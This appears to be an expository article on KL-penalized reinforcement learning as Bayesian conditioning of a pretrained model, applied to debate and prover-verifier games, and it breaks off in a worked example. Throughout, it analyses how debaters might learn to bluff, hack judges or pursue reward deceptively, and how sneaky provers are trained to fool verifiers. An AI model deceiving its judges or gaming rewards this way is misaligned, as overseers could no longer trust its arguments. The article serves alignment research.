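# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as conditioning a pretrained model, in debate and prover training

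## Debaters, provers and the penalty that ties them to the starting model

Developers of language models often finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and grows as the model moves away from a fixed copy of the model they started with. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this procedure as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

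Two proposals train models by having them argue. In debate, two models argue before a judge. In a prover-verifier game, one model tries to convince another that its solution is right. Researchers hope that arguing honestly is the winning strategy in both games. If the KL penalty makes the starting model act as a prior, what training produces may depend on that model as well as on the rules of the game.

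### Language models and how developers train them

A language model gives a probability to every possible text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one: from the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each candidate next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

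ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₖ ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁).

A user gives the model the beginning of a text (the prompt, x) and samples the rest (the output, y). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a language model is a policy if we treat a whole output as the action. The policy is usually written π(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x.

Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model imitates its sources, including their faults. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among these faults. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions with good responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning on instruction data as the typical way to obtain the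 initial policy for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning requires a reward r(x, y) for each output the policy writes, but no example answers. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to reward qualities that only people can judge, such as whether a passage of fiction continues in a cheerful tone. They showed human labelers four continuations at a time, asked them to pick the best, and trained a second model to predict the choice. This reward model then scored the policy's outputs. In other projects, the reward comes from an answer checker, another language model, or the result of a game.

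Reward alone is a poor objective because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output and loses the variety of the original model. If the reward model has errors, that output's score may also be much too high.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀, the fixed model that serves as the starting point. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. Then average over the outputs that π produces:

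KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over outputs y.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7.

Suppose a debater either argues honestly or bluffs, and the reference policy argues honestly 90% of the time and bluffs 10% of the time. Training brings both to 50%. The log-ratio is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the honest argument and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the bluff. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of the two under the trained policy, which is 0.51 nats. It would be log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats if the debater always bluffed and log(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats if it never did. If the reference policy gave bluffing zero probability, any bluffing by the trained debater would make the divergence infinite. The divergence also depends on direction. With the ratios inverted and averaged over the reference policy's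 outputs, the move to 50% would give 0.37 nats.

Since the probability of a text is a product over tokens, the log-ratios of the tokens add up. A long output can therefore have a large total divergence even if each token contributes little. For example, a hundred tokens that each contribute 0.01 nats add up to one nat. The KL budget of a training run is the total divergence allowed, or already reached, over a whole output or episode.

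The penalized objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where E denotes the average over prompts and over the trained policy's outputs. In words, it is the average reward minus a charge of β for every nat of divergence. The number β is the penalty coefficient. If winning a debate is worth 1 and β is 0.1, the debater that always bluffs pays 0.23. Constant bluffing then beats staying at the reference policy only if it raises the win rate by more than 23 percentage points.

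Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward for each output. They say it keeps the outputs varied and stops the policy from moving far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. One set of runs aimed for 8 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

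The reference policy can be a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned their base model on a corpus of books, and many later developers use a model they have already trained to follow instructions as the reference. The penalty preserves whatever behavior this earlier training produced.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to maximize its chance of winning. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

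Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a vacation destination. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to survey every consideration about every destination, because each debater has a motive to raise the point that would defeat the other's answer.

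The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, its inventors hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They also hope that gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, acknowledges that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

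Under the original rules, no debater has to lie, because each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one. Newer versions often give the debaters different roles. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposer, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. One model plays both roles under different prompts, starting from a supervised fine-tuned policy. A weaker model, frozen during training, judges each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward is the share r of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. This setup loses some of the original protection against lying, because a critic given a correct solution still earns more by persuading the judge that it is wrong. Honest play therefore depends more on the judge's ability to recognize false criticism.

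### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its game from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. The verifier gets a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover gets one whenever the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. They therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover can send the location of a plus, and the verifier can look there. If the image has no plus, the prover can do no better than point to the most similar patch, which a careful verifier rejects.

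The desired equilibrium is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a correct yes answer, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. Anil and colleagues show that whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order of play. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, before seeing the particular question, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If both commit at once, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover, and neither player can fix this by changing only its own strategy. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the answer.

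*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. A prompt makes the prover either helpful or sneaky. The prover earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, learns from problems with known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover and verifier train in alternating rounds, and the prover's objective includes a small KL penalty toward its initialization. Unlike debate, this game rewards one role for deceiving, to make the verifier more robust. If the verifier became sound, sneaky solutions would stop working, and the helpful prover would write correct solutions that a weaker model can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled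 Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the two roles but gives them to translators, which turn a separate solver's answer into a checkable proof.

### Which winning strategy will training find?

Theorists have worked mainly on the rules of debate. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a protocol meant to make such arguments lose. The paper shows that training to equilibrium gives correct answers with high probability, provided that no conclusion depends on a small set of evidence and that debaters claim only what they know. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further with a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does, and argues that dominant strategies are much easier to train for.

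In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would need to show before relying on a system that was pretrained and then trained by debate. The developer must establish that the game's global equilibrium is honest and, separately, that training reached it rather than stopping at a local equilibrium, where no small change in strategy helps but a very different one would do better. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence to rule out training stopping at a local equilibrium.

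The starting model matters because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy samples. A winning argument that the model writes once in ten attempts gets reinforced early, but one that it writes once in a billion may never appear, even if it would win. Where a game has several equilibria, the reference policy may also help determine which one training reaches. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) builds on an experiment with one small game in which changing the initial reference moved the equilibrium in the same direction.

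A penalty toward the starting model would plausibly help honest play. If that model mostly argues in good faith, bluffing incurs a larger penalty than honest argument, as in the example with 2.30 nats against 0.11. Deceptions fitted to one judge's blind spots are presumably rarer in ordinary text than plain bluffs, so their penalty would be larger still. The penalty also keeps debates similar to those on which someone has checked the judge, which should limit judge hacking, or winning reward through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task better. It might also make training more stable. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that has gone back to lying. Keeping debaters close to a fixed reference policy that can spot flaws would slow the forgetting.

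But KL divergence doesn't depend on whether what a policy says is true. If the numbers in the example were swapped, so that the reference policy bluffed nine times in ten, an always-honest policy would be the one with a divergence of 2.30 nats. This is realistic for a critic, because the penalty compares the trained critic with the reference policy under the same prompt, and a model told to attack a solution will often attack a correct one. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that asked for the strongest evidence against the proposer. A bad-faith attack would probably be closer to the reference policy under the second prompt than under the first.

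Honest play may also require skills that the starting model rarely shows. Buhl and colleagues note that a model may have learned something through rules of thumb, and that arguing for it step by step could take a very large tree of claims. The penalty discourages rare, excellent arguments as well as rare deceptions. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes relaxing it at tokens where the pretrained model is uncertain, to allow more exploration there.

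The reward matters as much as the KL distance from the starting model. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tests debate protocols, fears that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. If becoming more persuasive raises the win rate more per nat of KL than becoming more accurate does, a model trained under a tight KL limit will become more persuasive first.

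## Why a KL penalty makes reward act like Bayesian evidence

For each prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the reference policy with every output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues base their Bayesian reading on this formula. The reading is exact for some rewards and an analogy for others. A trained model may also differ from this optimal policy.

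### What reward does without the penalty

Suppose one output scores 0.8 and another 0.7. Every shift of probability from the 0.7 output to the 0.8 output raises the average reward, until the 0.7 output has no probability left. Training on reward alone therefore moves all of the policy's probability to the best-scoring output, or to some mixture of outputs that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A flawed reward or poor exploration can make it worse, but a policy that tried every output and received a perfectly accurate reward would still collapse, because variety does not raise the average reward.

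Collapsing to a single output isn't obviously a loss, since someone who asks for a summary wants one good summary. Korbak and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but they see two benefits in keeping a full distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and procedures that draw on the whole distribution often produce better text than the single most likely output.

When a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, many policies tie. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always repeats one winning output gets the same average reward as a policy that keeps all the original model's variety among winning outputs. The objective favors neither. In practice, training often produces the narrow kind of policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this across several domains, in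 tasks where many solutions earn equal or nearly equal reward.

### Deriving the target distribution

Fix a prompt and write π(y) for the probability of output y. The penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

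Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The distribution π* is the target distribution. Now replace π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z π*(y) and move the constant Z outside the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The highest possible value of J is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it. If the model can't represent π*, maximizing J still minimizes KL(π, π*) over the policies it can represent.

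Dymetman gives the identity in this exact form. Korbak and colleagues write that J is proportional to −KL(π, π*), which leaves out the constant β log Z. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the same optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero.

The debater's reference policy from the previous section argues honestly 90% of the time and bluffs 10% of the time. If every honest argument earns 0.5, every bluff earns 0.8, and β is 0.1, the honest weight is 0.9 × exp(5), or about 134, and the bluffing weight is 0.1 × exp(8), or about 298. Z is their sum, 432, so the target distribution bluffs 69% of the time. Its average reward is 0.707 and its divergence from the reference policy is 1.00 nats, so the KL penalty is 0.100 and the objective is 0.607. This equals 0.1 × log 432, as the identity requires. The objective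 would be 0.570 for always bluffing and 0.530 for staying at the reference policy.

### The same result from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule for an output y and an event E is

P(y | E) = P(y) · P(E | y) / P(E).

The target distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀(y) in place of the prior P(y), exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood P(E | y), and Z in place of P(E).

Korbak and colleagues show that this is Bayesian inference. They use control as inference, a framework they credit to a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, which treats choosing an action as inferring what an agent is likely to do, given that it acts optimally. They define a yes-or-no variable O for "optimal" and set P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). A probability can't exceed one, so the reward can't be positive. If r(y) is the log-probability that text y is inoffensive, then O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive.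 Bayes' rule then gives the starting model conditioned on writing inoffensive text, and Z is the probability that a random output of the starting model is inoffensive.

The penalized objective also appears in this derivation. For any policy π,

log P(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)] − KL(π, π₀).

The right-hand side is the objective with β = 1. It is smaller than the left-hand side by exactly KL(π, π*), so raising it brings the policy closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, in which they approximate a posterior they can't compute by adjusting a simpler distribution to make such a bound as high as possible. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the language model is the distribution being adjusted.

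Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older related method, rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains that it is the special case of KL-regularized reinforcement learning in which the prior is uniform, so every output starts out equally likely. When the prior is a language model, the optimum inherits what that model learned from text. Korbak also notes that the target distribution in KL-regularized training stays fixed, whereas most maximum-entropy algorithms keep updating theirs. In a debate against an opponent that is also learning, the reward for an argument changes as the opponent does, so the target distribution changes too. The section on Diplomacy discusses this complication.

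### When the update is exactly conditioning

Let a(y) be the probability that the judge accepts output y. If the reward is log a(y) and β is 1, then exp(r(y)/β) is just a(y), and the target distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) a(y) / Z.

This distribution is the reference policy conditioned on one acceptance by the judge. Filtering would produce the same distribution if we sampled from the reference policy until the judge accepted an output.

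With the same reward and a smaller β, the weight becomes a(y) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten, so the target distribution is the reference policy conditioned on ten independent acceptances of the same output. These are fresh verdicts from one judge, as when a developer samples a language-model judge ten times, rather than verdicts from ten judges with different weaknesses. An argument that reliably fools the judge will therefore be accepted all ten times.

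Many tasks use a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Suppose first that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output. Each accepted output then has its weight multiplied by exp(1/β), while rejected outputs keep their original weight. If the reference policy produces acceptable outputs with probability A, the target distribution produces them with probability

A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β)).

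As β approaches 0, the probability of acceptance under the target distribution approaches 1. Dymetman proves that this distribution then approaches the reference policy conditioned on acceptance. Accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so an accepted argument that was twice as common as another remains twice as common. At β = 0, there is no KL penalty to preserve these proportions, and all policies that always win tie again.

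The same β can have very different effects on different reference policies. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of outputs acceptable requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A reference policy that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no update. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

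When a judge's verdict on a given output varies, reinforcement learning no longer matches conditioning on a favorable verdict. It averages over the verdicts, so the effective reward is the acceptance probability a(y) rather than its logarithm, and the weight is exp(a(y)/β). In the example above, suppose an honest argument wins with probability 0.5 and a bluff with probability 0.8. Conditioning on one win would raise bluffing from 10% to 15%. Using the win probability as the reward, with β = 0.1, raises it to 69%. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of reward for their proposer, which earns the share of eight votes in its favor.

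For rewards like these, Fan describes a generalized Bayesian update, in which exp(r(y)/β) is a "pseudo-likelihood". It reweights the prior as a likelihood would, but it needn't be the probability of any actual event. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the target distribution unchanged, so one can shift any reward with a maximum until exp(r(y)/β) never exceeds one. One can then treat exp(r(y)/β) as the probability of some event, but that event is invented to fit the formula and has no meaning outside it.

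Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, recommend designing the reward so that the event being conditioned on has a meaning. A developer would ask people how likely an output is to have some property, and use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Failing that, they suggest a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update can raise one output's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

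### What a win is evidence of

In all these cases, the update depends on the judge's verdict. The event is "the judge is convinced", and whether the answer is true matters only so far as it affects the verdict. For honest play, Bayes' rule gives

P(honest | win) = P(win | honest) P(honest) / [P(win | honest) P(honest) + P(win | dishonest) P(dishonest)].

Conditioning on a win multiplies the odds of honest play by the honest win rate divided by the dishonest win rate. In the example, the reference policy's odds are 9 to 1 in favor of honesty. If honest arguments win half the time and bluffs win 80% of the time, one win multiplies the odds by 0.625, and the probability of honest play falls from 90% to 85%. Five independent wins lower it to 46%. If honest arguments instead win 80% of the time and bluffs win half the time, one win raises the probability from 90% to 94%.

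The prior is thus how often a debater is honest initially, and the judge's preferences determine whether rewards make honesty more or less likely. A mostly honest reference policy can delay the damage from a judge who prefers bluffs, but enough evidence in favor of bluffing will eventually outweigh it. The next section calculates how much evidence it takes to overcome the prior against strategies that are much rarer at the start.

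Hubinger and colleagues describe the same limit for conditioning in general. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is whatever process collected the training text. Such a model can be conditioned only on what the camera shows. In one of their examples, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond doesn't exclude the possibility that a thief took it and put a screen displaying a diamond in front of the lens. In debate, the judge plays the role of the camera, so conditioning on the judge's approval doesn't exclude a sufficiently good bluff.

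They add that one reward can fit several conditionals. A model rewarded for being helpful might behave as if its text began "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would explain the reward just as well. A reward for images that people find beautiful might lead the model to predict a more beautiful world, or a flatterer who has studied the rater's tastes.

This is consistent with the derivation's single optimum, because the formula fixes probabilities only for the prompts used in training, and descriptions that agree on those prompts can disagree on others. Suppose developers train a debater on mathematics problems that the judge can check. A debater who argues for what is true and one who argues for whatever this judge will accept would write much the same things on those problems, but they might not on a question the judge can't check. The penalized objective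 doesn't distinguish between them, because it is computed on the training problems.

Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that conditioning always describes a trained model correctly. They call the idea that it does the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". Training might instead produce an agent that pursues reward directly, perhaps deceptively. A model that predicts people must have some way to predict how they pursue goals, and training might lead the model to choose its own outputs with the same machinery. Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty could help prevent this, because it forces the model to remain capable of the broader prediction task. The derivation doesn't show which description is right, because it describes the distribution over outputs and not the computation that produces them.

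### How a trained model can miss the target

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a judge rewards bluffs, the target itself favors bluffs, and better training would only make the model match it more closely. Even with a good target, a developer who uses the Bayesian picture to predict a trained model's behavior can be wrong for several reasons.

The prior is rarely the base model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference policy in some runs. If an earlier stage of reinforcement learning reached its optimum and the next stage uses the result as its reference, the evidence from the two stages accumulates. The final target distribution is proportional to the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A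 bias toward confident answers learned in the first stage is then part of the second stage's prior.

Training stops before the policy reaches the target distribution π*, and when β is small, the policy can score almost perfectly while still being far from π*. By the identity, the gap between a policy's objective and the best possible value is β · KL(π, π*). With β = 0.01, a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best objective is 2 nats from π*, but the 0.02 difference would be hard to see on a plot of reward from 0 to 1.

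Some developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training when the KL divergence from the reference policy reaches a limit. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the formal result holds in that case, though they suspect the practical difference is small. Korbak and colleagues note that the Bayesian account also doesn't yet explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

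**The policy may drop parts of the target.** Training minimizes KL(π, π*), which averages over the policy's own outputs. Suppose the target distribution splits its probability equally between two ways of winning. A policy that drops one and reproduces the other perfectly has a KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that covers both but sometimes produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target can have a much higher KL. If a model can't match the target exactly, the objective therefore tends to favor covering part of it well over covering all of it roughly.

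Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence gets a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third token can't directly depend on the first. It can still make the two match by using the same token throughout. At β = 0.2, the optimized model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on a single sequence. Conditioning on success would have kept all nine matching sequences, with about 49% of the probability on the six whose middle token differs.

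Dymetman also fits the same model by minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes the model for leaving out valid sequences. The resulting model stays closer to the conditioned distribution but succeeds only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. A large language model can remember its first token, so the example demonstrates a mechanism but gives little indication of how large its effect is in practice. There is some evidence that the mechanism operates at scale. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the divergence while training language models and found that KL(π₀, π), which grows when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference policy produces, rose much higher than the divergence in the penalty as performance fell.

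Collapse can occur even when training matches the target distribution, because the target itself may be narrow. At β = 0.01, if one output earns 0.1 more reward than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, cites a 2025 proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that under common settings the target distribution concentrates on a single high-reward region, whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for a penalty on KL(π₀, π). If the best strategy starts with 10% of the probability, it ends with at least 90% whenever its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least nine times β, which is 0.09 at β = 0.01.

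Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model, which it does when differences in reward are small compared with β. When the differences are large, every strategy keeps a nonzero probability, but most of these probabilities may be too small to matter.

### When the code computes a different penalty

The derivation also assumes that the software applies the penalty in the formula, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that much of the software did not.

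Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where y is an output the policy π has just written and π₀ is the reference policy. This estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not. Changing the model changes the KL divergence by altering both the log-ratio of each output and which outputs the model writes. If a program minimizes the estimate by automatic differentiation, the gradient includes only the change in the log-ratios. For the simple estimate, those changes average out to zero, so the penalty adds noise and does nothing to hold the model near the reference policy.

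A popular alternative adds a correction that makes the estimate less noisy:

log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + π₀(y)/π(y) − 1.

This too is correct on average as an estimate. But differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(π₀, π), with the two distributions swapped. Combined with a reward, that leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has disappeared, and with it the interpretation of exp(r/β) as evidence.

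The swap can greatly weaken the protection against rare strategies. Suppose the reference policy bluffs 0.1% of the time, with the same rewards as before (0.5 for honesty and 0.8 for bluffing) and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then bluffs 2% of the time under the intended penalty and 67% of the time under the swapped one. KL(π₀, π) averages over outputs of the reference policy, so it penalizes a debater for giving up honest arguments but depends little on what replaces them.

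Many programs also sum a separate penalty for each token. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones, so at best it gives part of the correct gradient. They found these problems in widely used open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) likewise describes the differentiation error as common in open-source code.

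Shah and colleagues tested the consequences by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They tried each of the two estimates separately, either subtracting it from the reward or adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes using automatic differentiation.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple log-ratio | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
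| Simple log-ratio | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| With correction | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| With correction | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The correct version also produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. GRPO uses the version in the bottom row of the table. Training stays stable with that version, so developers get no warning that the penalty isn't the one in the formula. When a paper reports "a KL penalty with β = 0.04", the training may not have targeted the distribution π*, and readers would have to check the code to know.

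### Sampling the target distribution without training

If the optimum is a reweighted version of the starting model, it should be possible to sample from it without changing the model. Filtering does this for a yes-or-no reward, but it discards most samples when acceptable outputs are rare. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more efficient method for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The method runs fifteen copies of a frozen model in parallel, and a second, smaller model learns to predict how much reward each attempt will eventually earn. At selected steps, the algorithm randomly drops some attempts, most often those with the lowest predicted reward, and duplicates those with high predicted reward. With a perfect predictor and unlimited copies, the surviving attempts would follow the target distribution.

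Hwang and colleagues compared their method with running fifteen attempts to the end and keeping the best. In an online shopping task with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, a single attempt scored 0.16 on average, the best of fifteen scored 0.56, and their method scored 0.63. With GPT-4.1-mini on a crafting game, their method raised the score from 0.73 to 0.85. With the stronger GPT-5.1 on the same game, it scored 0.79, while the best of fifteen scored 0.89. They suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts were too similar and too good for the predictor to learn which ones to drop, so it sometimes discarded attempts that would have scored best.

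Hwang and colleagues also compared the method with reinforcement learning. On a set of simulated science experiments, a frozen 3-billion-parameter model with 25 parallel attempts outscored the same model after GRPO training. This suggests that the starting model could already do much of what training achieved there, as the Bayesian picture predicts. The result is weaker evidence that either method reached the target distribution, because they report the highest-scoring attempt in each batch, which will usually be better than a typical draw from π*, and their predictor estimates average future reward instead of the exponential average that the theory requires.

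The same technique could test whether the Bayesian account holds for debaters. A researcher could sample approximately from a frozen debater's target distribution, train a copy of the debater against the same judge with the same β, and compare how often bluffing appears in the samples and in the trained copy's arguments. A large difference would mean that training had done something other than condition the starting model on winning.

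## How far a KL budget can raise an unlikely strategy

How strongly a judge must prefer bluffs to overcome a mostly honest reference policy depends on β and on how rarely that policy bluffs. From the target distribution, we can calculate how much the probability of bluffing rises and the KL divergence, in nats, that this requires.

### How reward changes the odds

In the target distribution of Korbak and colleagues, the constant Z cancels when we compare two outputs. Suppose every output of strategy A earns the reward r_A and every output of strategy B earns r_B. Adding up the weights π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) within each strategy gives

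π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by exp(reward difference/β). A reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 2.3β multiplies them by ten.

Here π₀(A) is the total probability of all texts that follow strategy A. Any particular 300-word bluff has negligible probability, but a model can word the same bluff in many ways, and π₀(A) includes the probability of every version.

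Rewards usually vary within a strategy. The average of exp(r/β) over the strategy's outputs, weighted by their probability under the reference policy, then replaces the single exponential. This average depends heavily on the best outputs. Suppose honest arguments always win 60% of the time, while 99% of bluffs win 60% of the time and the other 1% win 90% of the time. The average bluff wins 60.3% of the time, barely more than an honest argument. But at β = 0.03, training multiplies the odds of bluffing by about 220, almost entirely because of the 1% of bluffs that win more often. A developer who samples a few bluffs from the reference policy and averages their win rates could miss this effect.

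### The cost of raising a strategy

Suppose the reference policy uses a strategy with probability p and the trained policy uses it with probability q. The KL divergence from the reference policy then splits into three parts:

KL(π, π₀) = [q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p))] + q · KL_in + (1−q) · KL_out.

The bracket is the part of the KL divergence that comes from changing how often the model uses the strategy. KL_in measures how much the relative probabilities have changed among outputs that follow the strategy, and KL_out does the same for all other outputs. Neither can be negative, so the bracket is the smallest KL divergence that can move the strategy's probability from p to q. The target distribution achieves this minimum when rewards are constant within each group, because it then does not change the relative probabilities within either group.

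A simpler bound follows. The bracket equals

q log(1/p) + (1−q) log(1/(1−p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log(1−q) is the entropy of the choice between using the strategy and not using it. Entropy over two options is at most log 2, and the middle term can't be negative. A policy with a KL budget of K nats must therefore satisfy

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p).

For a strategy that starts at one in 10,000, log(1/p) is 9.21. With a budget of one nat, the policy can use the strategy at most 18% of the time by this bound and 16% by the exact expression. For budgets well below a nat, the bound is too loose to be useful. At K = 0 it allows 7.5%, but the policy is unchanged and uses the strategy only 0.01% of the time.

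KL budgets of several nats are common. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one set of runs, which is enough to raise a strategy's probability from one in 10,000 to 90%, or from one in a million to 63%.

Developers usually report KL divergence as an average over prompts, which can hide where the policy has moved. If the reference policy bluffs once in 10,000 times on a prompt, a policy that always bluffs has a divergence of 9.21 nats on that prompt. A debater that always bluffs on the one question in ten where bluffing is rewarded, and otherwise stays at the reference policy, has an average divergence of only 0.92 nats. The bound still holds for its average rate of bluffing, which is 10%.

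### A debater with a rare bluff

In an invented example, a debater's reference policy bluffs once in 10,000 debates and otherwise argues honestly. Bluffs win 90% of the time and honest arguments win 60%. The reward is the probability of winning, and the opponent and judge stay fixed. The reward difference is 0.3, so the odds of bluffing under the target distribution are exp(0.3/β) times the odds under the reference policy.

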